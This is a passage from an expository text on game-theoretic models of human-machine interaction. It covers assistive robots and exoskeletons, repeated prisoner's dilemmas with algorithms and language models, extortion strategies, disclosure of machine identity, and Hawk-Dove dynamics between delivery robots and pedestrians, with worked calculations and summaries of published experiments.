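A robot that ignored her would push at 1.73, and her best response would then fall from 1 to 0.72. This matters in rehabilitation, where the purpose is to make the patient work. Drnach and Ting (2019) point out in *Ask this robot for a helping hand* that giving slightly less help than someone needs can stop them from slacking off. The robot can also make the opposite mistake and count on help that doesn't come. If it pushes at 1 because its model predicts that she will do the same, but she is too tired to push at all, its cost is 2 instead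 of the 1.73 it could have had.

People may not reach the equilibrium. Level-k models assume that each player thinks only a few steps ahead. A level-0 person acts as if alone and pushes at 1.73. A level-1 robot best-responds with 0.72, a level-2 person responds to the robot with 1.16, and a level-3 robot responds to her with 0.93. These values approach 1, but a real person could stop at any level. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) therefore computes a bank of level-k policies in advance and uses them as candidate models of the person while the two share control.

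### Who leads

In the handle game the players are symmetrical and neither leads. A smaller game, with no clock, shows what leading does. Let m be the pace that an exoskeleton sets and h the pace at which the person walks, both measured from the pace she finds most comfortable. She picks h to minimise

(h − m)² + h²

because it is tiring to fight the machine and also tiring to walk fast. The machine picks m to minimise

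(m − 1)² + (h − 1)²

because its designer wants both at 1. Her best response is h = m/2. The machine's is m = 1, whatever she does. Simultaneous play therefore gives m = 1 and h = 0.5, with costs of 0.50 to her and 0.25 to the machine.

If the machine leads, it can take her response into account before choosing. Substituting h = m/2 into its cost gives (m − 1)² + (m/2 − 1)², which is lowest at m = 1.2. She then walks at 0.6, and the costs are 0.72 to her and 0.20 to the machine. Raising m from 1 to 1.2 adds 0.04 to the machine's cost directly but saves it 0.09 by speeding her up. The machine gains by exploiting her best response, and she can't prevent this by choosing a better h, because h = m/2 is already the best she can do. She would gain nothing by leading, since the machine's best response is always m = 1.

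The machine can do even better by committing to a rule instead of a number. Suppose it follows m = 3 − 2h, so it speeds up whenever she slows down. Her best choice is now h = 0.9, which makes m = 1.2. The machine sets the same pace as before, but she walks 50% faster. The costs are 0.90 to her and 0.05 to the machine. Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. Like the bookkeeper's promise to check, the rule works only if the machine keeps to it.

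Leadership can also help the follower. If the machine's second term is h² instead, its cost still favours a pace of 1 but now increases with her effort. Simultaneous play still gives m = 1 and h = 0.5, but a machine that leads chooses m = 0.8, and she walks at 0.4. Her cost falls from 0.50 to 0.32 and the machine's falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Whether she gains from being led depends on whether the machine's costs make it speed her up or slow her down.

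### Experiments on steering people

People may not respond to a machine in the way these calculations assume. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested this in three online experiments, each with 20 different people. Participants set h by moving a cursor and tried to keep a bar as short as possible. The bar's height showed the participant's cost, which depended on h and on the machine's hidden action m, and was zero at h = 0.1, m = 0.7. The machine's cost was ½m² + h² − hm, which is zero when both actions are zero.

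The machine's goal was the same throughout, and only its way of adapting differed. The two cost functions give these predictions:

| How the machine adapts | Predicted h, m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds m fixed at its Nash value | −0.20, −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Matches her at once (m = h) | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimates her response and best-responds to it | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
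| Adjusts its rule to lower its own cost | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The first experiment compared seven speeds of machine adaptation over 14 trials of 40 seconds each. With the slowest machine, people ended up near the Nash equilibrium, and with the fastest, near the outcome in which the person leads. The fastest machine replied to every movement immediately, so people learned from the bar what effect their movements had once the machine had replied. A leader needs to know that effect, so the faster machine was better for the person.

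In the second experiment, the machine ran each rule twice, adding a constant to m the second time, and measured how far the person moved in response. It then switched to the best rule against that response, and repeated the whole process ten times. By the end, the machine's rules had moved significantly towards the predicted ones, but people's actions had not moved significantly. The machine's cost rose, so it did worse after modelling the person than it had by matching her.

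The third machine varied how strongly m followed h and kept the changes that lowered its own cost. In theory it should settle on m = (5/11)h, because the bar is then shortest when h = 0, which is the machine's optimum. Chasnov and colleagues found that after ten rounds the machine's cost did not differ significantly from the lowest possible cost, though its rule still differed from the predicted one. People kept the bar as short as they could throughout, which allowed the machine to steer them toward its optimum.

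That machine raised the person's predicted cost from 0.080 to 0.096, but her cost would have been even higher, at 0.144, with the machine that never adapted. Whether steering harmed her therefore depends on which machine she would have had instead.

These experiments are good evidence that people learn to respond well to a machine's rule even when they can't see it, but weaker evidence about whether people can resist steering. The researchers chose what participants were trying to achieve, so nobody had a goal of their own to defend. Chasnov and colleagues note that someone who worked out what the machine was doing could start to reason about its rules too, and that the machine could then reason one level higher. They didn't see this happen, but it was unlikely because participants couldn't see the machine's actions.

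### Cars that plan around a driver's reaction

In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues applied the leader–follower idea to driving. Their autonomous car learned a driver's reward function from examples of human driving, then planned a short way ahead, assuming the driver would best-respond to its plan. This planning produced tactics that nobody had programmed, such as cutting in front of a driver to slow her down, or backing up a little at a crossing so that she would go first. People in a driving simulator generally reacted as the car's model predicted.

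The second of these tactics helps the driver and the first probably doesn't, although the same method produced both. The first is also dangerous if the model of the driver is wrong. If merging gains the car 1 point when the driver brakes and loses it 100 points when she doesn't, merging is worthwhile only if she brakes more than 99 per cent of the time. A model can predict most drivers well without being that reliable.

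Alternatively, the robot can plan for the worst case. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) treats the person as an opponent who sees the robot's action and then does whatever raises the robot's cost most. The robot is still the leader, but it no longer relies on the person's cooperation. This makes it overly cautious, and a car that always planned for the driver to accelerate might never merge in heavy traffic.

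### Inferring a person's costs from her movements

A robot in contact with a person has to estimate her costs while the two are moving. Researchers call this problem an inverse differential game. It works like inverse reinforcement learning, except that the robot looks for costs that make her movements a best response to its own. In the handle game, suppose the robot pushes at p_r = 1 and measures her pushing at p_h = 2. If w is the weight she puts on squared error, her best response satisfies p_h² + 2p_h p_r = w, so w is 8. A robot that ignored its own help would get 4 and underestimate by half how much she cares about accuracy.

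Li, Carboni and colleagues (2019), in *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction*, built a robot that made this kind of estimate while a person reached for a target, holding a handle on the robot's arm. The robot used the difference between the predicted and actual motion to estimate how the person turned errors into force. According to Drnach and Ting, the robot helped more when someone was too weak to finish the task, and moved from assisting people to challenging them as they improved. Simulations also covered a person whose strength slowly returned and one whose strategy varied widely, as it might after an injury. The tests with people used healthy volunteers, so the case for using the robot in rehabilitation rests mainly on the simulations.

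With this method, the robot learns nothing about her when the task is going perfectly. If she pushes in proportion to the error, and the error is zero, her push is zero whatever her costs are. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (Hafs, Farr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by planning over a short future period. Its model includes the force that each player needs to follow the path and carry a load, as well as the force needed to correct errors. The robot repeatedly guesses her costs, solves the game, compares the predicted forces and movements with recent measurements, and adjusts the guess.

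In a test of the method, 30 healthy young adults wore a robotic wrist exoskeleton carrying a 1 kg load and tracked a moving target. Ten of them followed instructions to be active for one minute and passive for another. The estimated weight on position error levelled off within about 15 seconds when they were active and fell close to zero when they were passive.

The other 20 alternated between trials with and without the robot's help. They used less force and made smaller errors when it helped. Differences between people accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the estimated weights, and variation within the same person for 26 per cent, so the estimates reflected something fairly stable about each individual.

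The same 20 people then tried four settings of λ, which controls how much weight the robot gives to their effort relative to its own. At λ = 0 the robot mostly saves its own effort, and at λ = 1 it mostly saves theirs. As λ rose, people pushed less, the robot pushed more, and tracking hardly changed. People and the robot coordinated best at the middle settings, 0.5 and 0.7. At λ = 1, people's individual styles no longer matched those they had shown at the other settings. *SoftNash* (2025) applies a related idea to remotely operated robots, using a single setting to soften the robot's equilibrium strategy so that its guidance doesn't work against the operator.

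Hafs and colleagues regard these results as compelling evidence that people control their movements in a game-like way. But the estimated weight on position error fell as λ rose, which complicates that interpretation. If the weight measured a fixed preference and people were playing the equilibrium, it should have been the same at every setting, and only the forces should have changed. Either people cared less about accuracy when the robot did more, or the estimated weight included part of their reaction to the robot as well as their preference. The model also underestimated how hard people pushed. The researchers suggest that the weights could serve as a marker of a patient's motor control, but clinicians would at least have to compare patients at the same λ, and nobody in the study had an impairment.

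### Costs that her responses do not reveal

Even perfect measurements may not show what a person wants from the machine. Someone whose cost is (h − m)² + h² responds with h = m/2. So does someone whose cost is

(h − m)² + h² + 2(m − 1)²

because the extra term depends only on m, which she doesn't control. A machine that set m to different values and watched h could never tell the two people apart. But the first is best off with m = 0 and the second with m = 0.8. If the machine assumed the simpler cost and helpfully set m to 0, the second person's cost would be 2 instead of 0.40.

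The machine can find out by giving her some control over m. If it follows the rule m = h, the first person chooses 0 and the second chooses 2/3. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) uses this to find the best pair of actions for the person without estimating her cost function. Suppose her cost is ½h² + ½m², which is lowest when both actions are zero, but the machine's current guess for m is 0.6. The machine first holds m at 0.6, and she chooses h = 0. It then follows m = h + 0.6, and she moves to h = −0.3 because this brings m down to 0.3. The machine takes 0.3 as its new guess. Repeating the two steps halves the error each time.

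They tested this with 80 people, who each controlled one action while the machine controlled another. Three more groups of 20 played versions in which the person, the machine or both controlled two actions. Participants again had to keep a shape on the screen small, this time a circle. In all four versions, the machine's guesses converged towards the best actions within ten rounds, and in the simplest version they closely matched simulations. The technique is almost the same as the one that steered people to the machine's optimum in 2023. Both machines vary how strongly they follow the person, but the 2023 machine uses the results to lower its own cost, while this one uses them to find where the person's cost is lowest.

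Isa and colleagues also assigned the cost to their participants, which they name as a key limitation. They propose testing the method on assisted walking, where people are known to minimise the energy they use and researchers can measure it from their breathing. Rehabilitation would be harder, because a patient relearning to reach may want a stronger arm in three months, but her movements over the next ten seconds could mostly reflect how tiring the arm is to lift. A robot that minimised that cost would do the reaching for her. A robot that made her work harder, as she might well have asked it to, would be steering her against the cost it had measured.

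## Modelling repeated dealings between people and algorithms

Many dealings between people and machines come in separate rounds. A shopkeeper who orders from a supplier's sales program every month sees how each order turned out before placing the next, so either side can punish the other for cheating. People respond by cooperating more. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they cooperated in 56.1 per cent of their decisions when they kept the same partner, and in 28.5 per cent when partners changed.

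In the parcel game, Ann and Ben swapped parcels once, and each did best by sending an empty box. Suppose instead that after every swap there is a probability δ that they will swap again.

### How likely another round has to be

Say that Ben cooperates until Ann cheats him, and then defects for good. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. If Ann always cooperates, she can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). If she cheats, she gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Multiplying both by (1 − δ), cooperation is at least as good when

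3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ

which means δ ≥ 1/2. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, give the general condition. The chance of another round must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from cheating a cooperator, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous around 1980, when it won two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. If Ben plays tit-for-tat, Ann can cheat once and then go back to cooperating. She gets 5 instead of 3 in the first round and 0 instead of 3 in the second, when Ben retaliates, and after that both cooperate again. By cheating she gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one, so it doesn't benefit her when 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3.

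When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, Ann's best response to tit-for-tat is to defect every other round. At δ = 0.6, for example, alternating is worth 7.8, compared with 7.5 for always cooperating and 6.5 for always defecting.

These results depend on neither player knowing when the game will end. If both knew that the twelfth swap was the last, neither would cooperate in it. Cooperating in the eleventh would then bring no reward in the twelfth, so neither would cooperate in the eleventh either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier swap.

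### Other equilibria, and mistakes

Repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. If Ben always defects, Ann does best by defecting as well, no matter how likely another round is.

Equilibria can also favour one player. Suppose Ben always cooperates, Ann cheats him in every third round, and both defect permanently after any departure from this pattern. Ann averages 3.67 per round and Ben 2. With δ = 0.8, neither can gain by departing from the pattern, since even Ben does better with an average of 2 than with the 1 per round he would get from permanent defection. More generally, the folk theorem shows that if δ is close enough to 1, almost any division of the gains that gives each player more than 1 can be sustained in equilibrium. Which equilibrium occurs then depends on what each player expects of the other.

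Some threats are also not worth carrying out. Suppose δ is 0.8, both play tit-for-tat, and Ben has just cheated Ann. If she retaliates, they take turns cheating each other, and her payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on are worth 13.9. If she cooperates instead, both cooperate from then on, which is worth 15 to her.

Mistakes make the choice of strategy matter more. If each player has a 1 per cent chance per round of sending an empty box by accident, two grim-trigger players have only a 37 per cent chance of still cooperating after 50 rounds. Two tit-for-tat players can recover only through another mistake. In a very long game they spend equal time in all four cells of the table and average 2.25 each, however rare the mistakes are.

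A more forgiving version of tit-for-tat responds to a defection by cooperating with probability g. A cheat then loses only 3δ(1 − g) on average in the next round, and this loss must still be at least 2 to deter cheating. At δ = 0.9, the strategy can forgive up to about a quarter of defections without making cheating worthwhile.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. Two players using it return to cooperation two rounds after a mistake. With these payoffs, though, it doesn't deter cheating. Someone who always defects against it alternates between 5 and 1, starting with 5, and so averages 3, the same as under mutual cooperation.

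### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies, which they called zero-determinant, that fix the relation between the two players' payoffs whatever the other player does. Some are extortionate, and give their user a fixed multiple of whatever the other player gains above the payoff from mutual defection.

The table shows one that takes three times as much. "Surplus" means payoff above 1.

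| Last round | Program's surplus | Person's surplus | Program's surplus − 3 × person's | Program's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 9/13 |
| Only the program cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 0 |
| Only the person cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/13 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the last column is the fourth column's entry divided by 13, plus 1 if the program has just cooperated or 0 if it has just defected. The program's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling over a long game, so the fourth column must average zero across the rounds. The program's average surplus is therefore three times the person's.

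A player who always cooperates with this program gets 1.91 per round, while the program gets 3.73. If she always defects, they each get 1. A player who cares only about her own payoff should therefore cooperate.

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people cooperate with extortionate and generous programs. Sixty biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, without knowing what they were playing against. Two programs were extortionate, and two were generous, bearing most of the loss whenever the two sides fell short of full cooperation. Against all four, a person could earn the most by always cooperating.

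The extortionate programs outscored their opponents, as they must in theory. But people cooperated with them only 34.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.7 per cent for the generous programs, and the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion never cooperated. Against the stronger extortioner, a person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said a wish for equality had affected their decisions, so a model that counts only money misstates their payoffs.

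Hilbe and colleagues doubted that people just needed longer to learn, because the generous programs were equally complex and offered similar rewards for cooperating. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play the strong versions for either 60 or 500 rounds, and told half of them that the opponent was a computer. The generous program again earned more against students who weren't told. Against students who were told and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program earned 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26, though students cooperated about equally often with both. Neither the knowledge nor the extra rounds had this effect alone. People seem to resent an unfair split less when they know that a machine is behind it, but they still need time to discover that giving in earns them more.

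People try extortion on one another too. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that extortion succeeds only when it is part of a Nash equilibrium, and that cooperation otherwise breaks down. Power over the other player helps extortion succeed. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where some players could replace their partners, those who used extortion earned 27.1 cents and those who didn't earned 22.1. A large buyer's purchasing program could have similar power if it can replace one supplier with another.

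### An algorithm that can make promises

An algorithm playing an unfamiliar partner has to find a good equilibrium within a few rounds. In *Cooperating with Machines* (2017 preprint, published 2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues compared 25 algorithms across many two-player games. The best overall, S++, did well with other programs but did not consistently establish cooperation with people. The researchers then added messages to S++ and called the result S#.

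S# first computes a set of candidate strategies from the rules of the game. It also keeps an aspiration level, the average payoff it treats as achievable. It picks a strategy that could reach that level and that fits the partner's latest proposal, follows it for several rounds, and then adjusts the aspiration level in line with what it earned. Each candidate strategy corresponds to a plan that people can understand, so S# can announce what it is about to do using a fixed list of 19 phrases.

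In the last of three studies, 66 people played three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, against the algorithm S# or each other. They could not see who their partner was. Neither pairs of people nor pairs of a person and S# cooperated often without messages, but mutual cooperation doubled in both when players could send them. Two copies of S# did better than two people, because people sometimes abandoned cooperation once it was established, which nearly always left them worse off, and many broke their promises.

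### When people know that the partner is a machine

Crandall and colleagues' participants did not know when they were playing against an algorithm. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, without messages, with either a person or S++. They told about half of each group truthfully whether their partner was a person or a machine, and told the rest the opposite. This separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of the label.

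People cooperated 46 per cent of the time with bots and 41 per cent with humans, mostly because cooperation between humans declined over the game. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the bot's advantage. This drop was not significant in the first round, but it was by the second, whatever the partner had done, and it lasted for the rest of the 50 rounds. Telling a further 190 people that they would do better to treat the bot as a human made no difference.

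The bot's own learning may have prolonged the problem. Its aspiration level fell when people defected, and fell further when they knew it was a bot. A lower level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, asked why people treat machines this way. They used games played only once, so that reputation and retaliation could not affect the results. Each participant faced either another person or an AI agent that made each choice as often as people do. In their Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second choose between 70 each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. In the other games, both players choose at the same time.

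| Game | Participants | Points gained by exploiting a cooperator | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 403 in both roles | 30 | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 201 | 30 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 204 | 30 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 205 | −50 | 86% | 80% |

People expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would. In the Trust game, 83 per cent of second players expected the AI to cooperate, and 79 per cent expected a human to. They still exploited the AI more, but only in games where exploiting a cooperator earned them more points. In Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator scores more than the partner but 50 points less than she would by cooperating. There, 86 per cent cooperated with a human and 80 per cent with the AI, a difference that was not significant. This counts against the idea that people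 mainly want to beat machines.

The results may not apply everywhere. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan in 2021. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated 41 per cent of the time with people and 42 per cent with the AI. As second players in the Trust game, they cooperated 66 per cent of the time with people and 56 per cent with the AI. That 10-point gap was not statistically significant, though a sample of this size could miss a modest difference. The American gap was clearly larger, at 41 points.

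### Language models as partners

Language models can discuss a game in ordinary conversation, which S# could not. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people each play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. The instructions stated that the partner was an AI. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and after each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another. With these payoffs, cooperation is a best response to either grim trigger or tit-for-tat when δ is at least 0.35.

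People who couldn't chat with the AI cooperated only 49 per cent of the time, although the chance of another round was far above the threshold. Cooperation rose to 84 per cent with one conversation before the first round, and to 85 per cent with a conversation before every round. The AI cooperated in the first round of at least about nine games in ten, whether or not there was a chat, so the improvement came from the people. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first.

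A comparison group chatted with another person instead before every round. People cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a human partner, although the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games. The most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with the AI, each at an estimated 40 per cent. These estimates are uncertain because the two strategies look identical when the partner never defects. People kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish, which is less surprising given that retaliation can bring little benefit.

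The comparison has some weaknesses. People had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but 40 with each other, and the human pairs played at a different university. The experiment also had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether people who couldn't chat with their partner would have cooperated more with a person than with the AI.

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,152 people played ten rounds with a new partner each time and exchanged messages before each round. Those who faced language models knew it. The researchers made each model selfish, cooperative or fair. A fair model balanced its own interest against the common one, with a slight preference for its own. Only the fair models got as much cooperation as human partners did. People cooperated significantly less with the models that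 always cooperated, and less again with the selfish ones.

Of the three kinds of agent, people cooperated most with the fair agents, which occasionally broke their promises. This doesn't show that breaking promises helps, because the fair agents also differed from the others in their messages and reasoning.

The two experiments' results seem to conflict about an AI that nearly always cooperates. The difference may be that GPT-5.2's play was closest to tit-for-tat and its partner had to face it again, so exploiting it would lower the partner's later payoffs. Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents never defected, and their partners moved on after each round, so people could learn that this kind of agent was safe to exploit.

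Crandall and colleagues' finding that messages help has therefore held up with language models. The loss of cooperation that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues measured has not held up in every setting, since people who can talk to a partner they know is a machine may cooperate with it as much as with a person. But they measured that loss in games without messages, where neither new experiment overturns it. Anwar and Georgalos themselves cite three papers from 2025 in which cooperation fell when people knew they faced an AI. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls the "machine penalty" a recurrent finding, but concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. Labels may matter less in groups. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that when people saw only anonymous totals, the group's behaviour predicted their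 cooperation, but the partner's label did not.

### Why people cooperate less with machines

Suppose that guilt lowers Ann's payoff from cheating a cooperative partner from 5 to 5 − k. Against permanent retaliation, she now cooperates if δ is at least

(2 − k)/(4 − k)

If k is 1 for a person and 0 for a machine, she needs a δ of at least 1/3 to cooperate with a person and at least 1/2 to cooperate with a machine. She treats them differently only when δ lies between these values.

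The one-shot experiments support this explanation. American participants felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting AI agents. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, and Americans who had done so rated theirs at 0.7. Japanese participants also exploited AI agents less. However, participants gave these ratings after the game, so the ratings cannot prove that anticipated guilt restrained anyone.

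Guilt does not easily explain a gap that lasts for 50 rounds. If people had expected the bot to retaliate, most should have cooperated out of self-interest. They may have thought that a program would play the same way whatever they did, in which case defecting is a best response however long the game. S++ does punish prolonged defection, but it also tentatively forgives lapses, so people may have been slow to notice the punishment. A conversation could correct this belief quickly, which would fit the large effect of a single chat with GPT-5.2. But expected retaliation can't explain the Trust game result, because an anonymous human partner couldn't retaliate there either.

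People may also doubt that anyone benefits when a machine earns points. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* notes that more than 160 behavioural studies of human–machine cooperation differ fundamentally in how they implement the machine's payoffs. Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI was aware of the points both sides could earn, but this does not imply that someone would receive the money. This doubt is hard to separate from a lack of guilt, since people who believe they are cheating nobody have no reason to feel guilty. Paying the machine's earnings to a real person, and telling participants so, would help to separate the two. It would also be closer to the shopkeeper's situation, because whatever she takes from the sales program comes from the supplier.

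### Disclosure

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggested that people might reasonably agree to let some machines pass as human if cooperation improved enough. They compared this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. The agreement would have to be a general policy, because a machine that asked a person for permission to hide its nature would already have revealed it. In Nature Middle East (2019), Mittelstadt argued instead that people should have a right to know they are dealing with a machine in most situations, and at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

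Cooperating more with a program does not always benefit the person. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people who cooperated more with bots also earned more. But in the 500-round extortion games, people were easier to extort when they knew they faced a computer. They cooperated 68 per cent of the time, and the program's three-to-one rule left them with only about 1.65 per round.

A policy of concealment might also not produce the ten points found in the 2019 experiment. Those participants had no particular reason to doubt what the researchers told them about their partner. If people knew that programs could legally pose as humans, they would have reason to suspect every stranger and might cooperate less with real people. Concealment may be unnecessary for language models anyway. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, fair agents matched human partners even when they were labelled as agents,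 and the main results were the same when the team repeated the experiment without saying whether partners were human.

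## Deciding whether a model of animal behaviour fits people and machines

Biologists have worked out how animals should fight, wait, bluff and help one another, and a modeller can save a lot of work by borrowing their results. But those results depend on natural selection, so they apply to people and machines only if some other process has the same effect. That process needs a population whose members behave differently from one another, and a form of copying that spreads behaviours with higher payoffs.

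### What could replace natural selection

Suppose that a firm's delivery robots share the pavements with pedestrians. Four processes could change how the two sides treat each other:

| Process | What varies | What decides which behaviour spreads | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers switch firms | Rival delivery services | Price and punctuality | Months |
| Developers keep or drop software | Versions of the robots' program | Revenue, complaints and accidents | Weeks to months |
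| Developers retrain a program | Actions the program might take | The training reward | Hours to weeks |
| Pedestrians learn | Habits on the pavement | Delays and near misses | One encounter to several years |

These processes can favour different behaviour. Customers may prefer a firm whose robots push past pedestrians, because the parcels arrive sooner. The pedestrians' delays affect the software only if a pedestrian complains or someone gets hurt. A modeller therefore has to decide which process matters most for the question.

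Retraining seems the least like evolution, because a single program is not a population. But the program's possible actions can form one. Say that it takes action i with probability xᵢ. Each time action i earns a reward r, between 0 and 1, training raises its probability by αr(1 − xᵢ) and shrinks the others in proportion. Averaged over all the actions the program might take, the change in xᵢ per step is

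αxᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

where fᵢ is the average reward for action i and f̄ is the program's average reward overall. This is the replicator equation, with α setting the speed. In a neural network, changing one behaviour usually changes others too, so the equation is only a rough guide to real training.

Unlike natural selection, developers can plan ahead and give every robot a new strategy overnight. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) resists only rare alternatives, so one that could withstand a few experimental robots might not survive an update to the whole fleet. Human genes change too slowly to matter here, so the human half of the model has to describe how people learn.

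### Hawk–Dove with two populations

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, used the Hawk–Dove game to predict how people and AI will get along. In their version, an AI system plays Hawk when it pursues its objectives without constraint, and people play Hawk when they respond by regulating or disconnecting it. They expect a mixed equilibrium, in which neither competition nor cooperation dominates.

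On the pavement, a Hawk keeps going and a Dove steps aside. With the same payoffs as before (V = 4 for the prize and C = 10 for an injury), a single population settles at 40 per cent Hawks, because each Hawk does worse the more Hawks it meets. But in this contest a pedestrian always faces a robot, so extra Hawks among the pedestrians lower the robots' payoffs and leave other pedestrians' payoffs unchanged.

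Let x be the share of Hawks among pedestrians and y the share among robots. The replicator equation for each population is then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 5y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 5x)

Both shares stay at 0.4 only until something disturbs them. If 41 per cent of pedestrians and 39 per cent of robots are Hawks, pedestrians do slightly better as Hawks and robots do slightly better as Doves. Each side's change makes the other's more profitable, so the gap widens. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle, because the populations approach it from some directions and move away in others. Unless the two shares start exactly equal, one side ends up all Hawks, earning 4 per contest, and the other all Doves, earning nothing.

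The definition of an ESS leads to the same conclusion. When 40 per cent of robots are Hawks, a pedestrian earns 1.2 with either action, so pedestrians who change their mixture do neither better nor worse than the rest. In a single population, they would lose on the definition's tie-breaker because they would sometimes meet each other. Pedestrians never meet each other in this contest, so the tie-breaker doesn't separate them from the rest either, and nothing returns them to the original mixture. Selten (1988) proved in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, first published in 1980, that every evolutionarily stable strategy is pure if two opponents always have different roles. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof cite the handbook chapter by Hammerstein and Selten that covers this result, but they do not discuss what the result implies for their prediction.

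An animal can often be an owner one day and an intruder the next. Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games*, analysed populations whose members carry a rule for each role. In contests over territory where injury is severe enough, they also found saddles in the middle and two opposite stable outcomes. They considered separate populations appropriate for species that evolve together, such as hosts and parasites. Separate populations also suit robots and pedestrians, since neither ever takes the other's role.

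People behave this way in the laboratory. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, had participants play Hawk–Dove continuously for 120 seconds at a time. When everyone belonged to one population, play converged closely to the mixed equilibrium. When the same people played the game in two populations, they moved clearly towards the unequal outcome, with one population playing Hawk and the other playing Dove.

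### Which side ends up as the Hawks

Both unequal outcomes are stable, so the ESS test cannot predict which one will occur. In *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, Huttegger and Zollman criticise the method more generally because it shows that nothing can invade a population, but not that the population is likely to evolve.

Here, how fast each population adapts affects which one ends up as the Hawks. Suppose robots adapt ten times as fast as pedestrians. If both populations start with 20 per cent Hawks, both become more aggressive, but the robots pass 40 per cent first. Pedestrians then do better by stepping aside, and the robots end up as the Hawks. If both populations start out aggressive, the faster one ends up as the Doves. With 60 per cent Hawks among pedestrians and 90 per cent among robots, for example, the robots respond faster to the collisions and fall below 40 per cent first.

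A firm that plans ahead could avoid this. If it kept every robot playing Hawk and accepted the collisions, pedestrians would eventually learn to step aside. The firm would then be a leader in the game-theoretic sense, and the outcome would depend on what regulators let it do while pedestrians were learning.

The stronger side can still do better by giving way. Suppose that robots would win a fraction s of fights, but pedestrians never give way. A robot gets 0 by giving way and 4s − 10(1 − s) by fighting, so fighting is worthwhile only if s is above 0.71. Even robots that would win seven fights in ten would do better to give way. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) called it paradoxical for the stronger side to give way to the weaker, and thought this unlikely in nature. It requires both sides to know for certain which is stronger. They also showed that in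 waiting contests over a prize worth more to one side, a population that at first ignored this difference would not evolve towards the paradoxical outcome.

Some conditions favour a mixture. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, studied two populations whose members meet both their own kind and the other, and found three outcomes that depend on how often the populations meet. With the payoffs used here, the mixture is stable if fewer than half of all contests are between a robot and a pedestrian. Between 50 and 60 per cent, one population is all Doves while the other still mixes. Above 60 per cent, one is all Hawks and the other all Doves.

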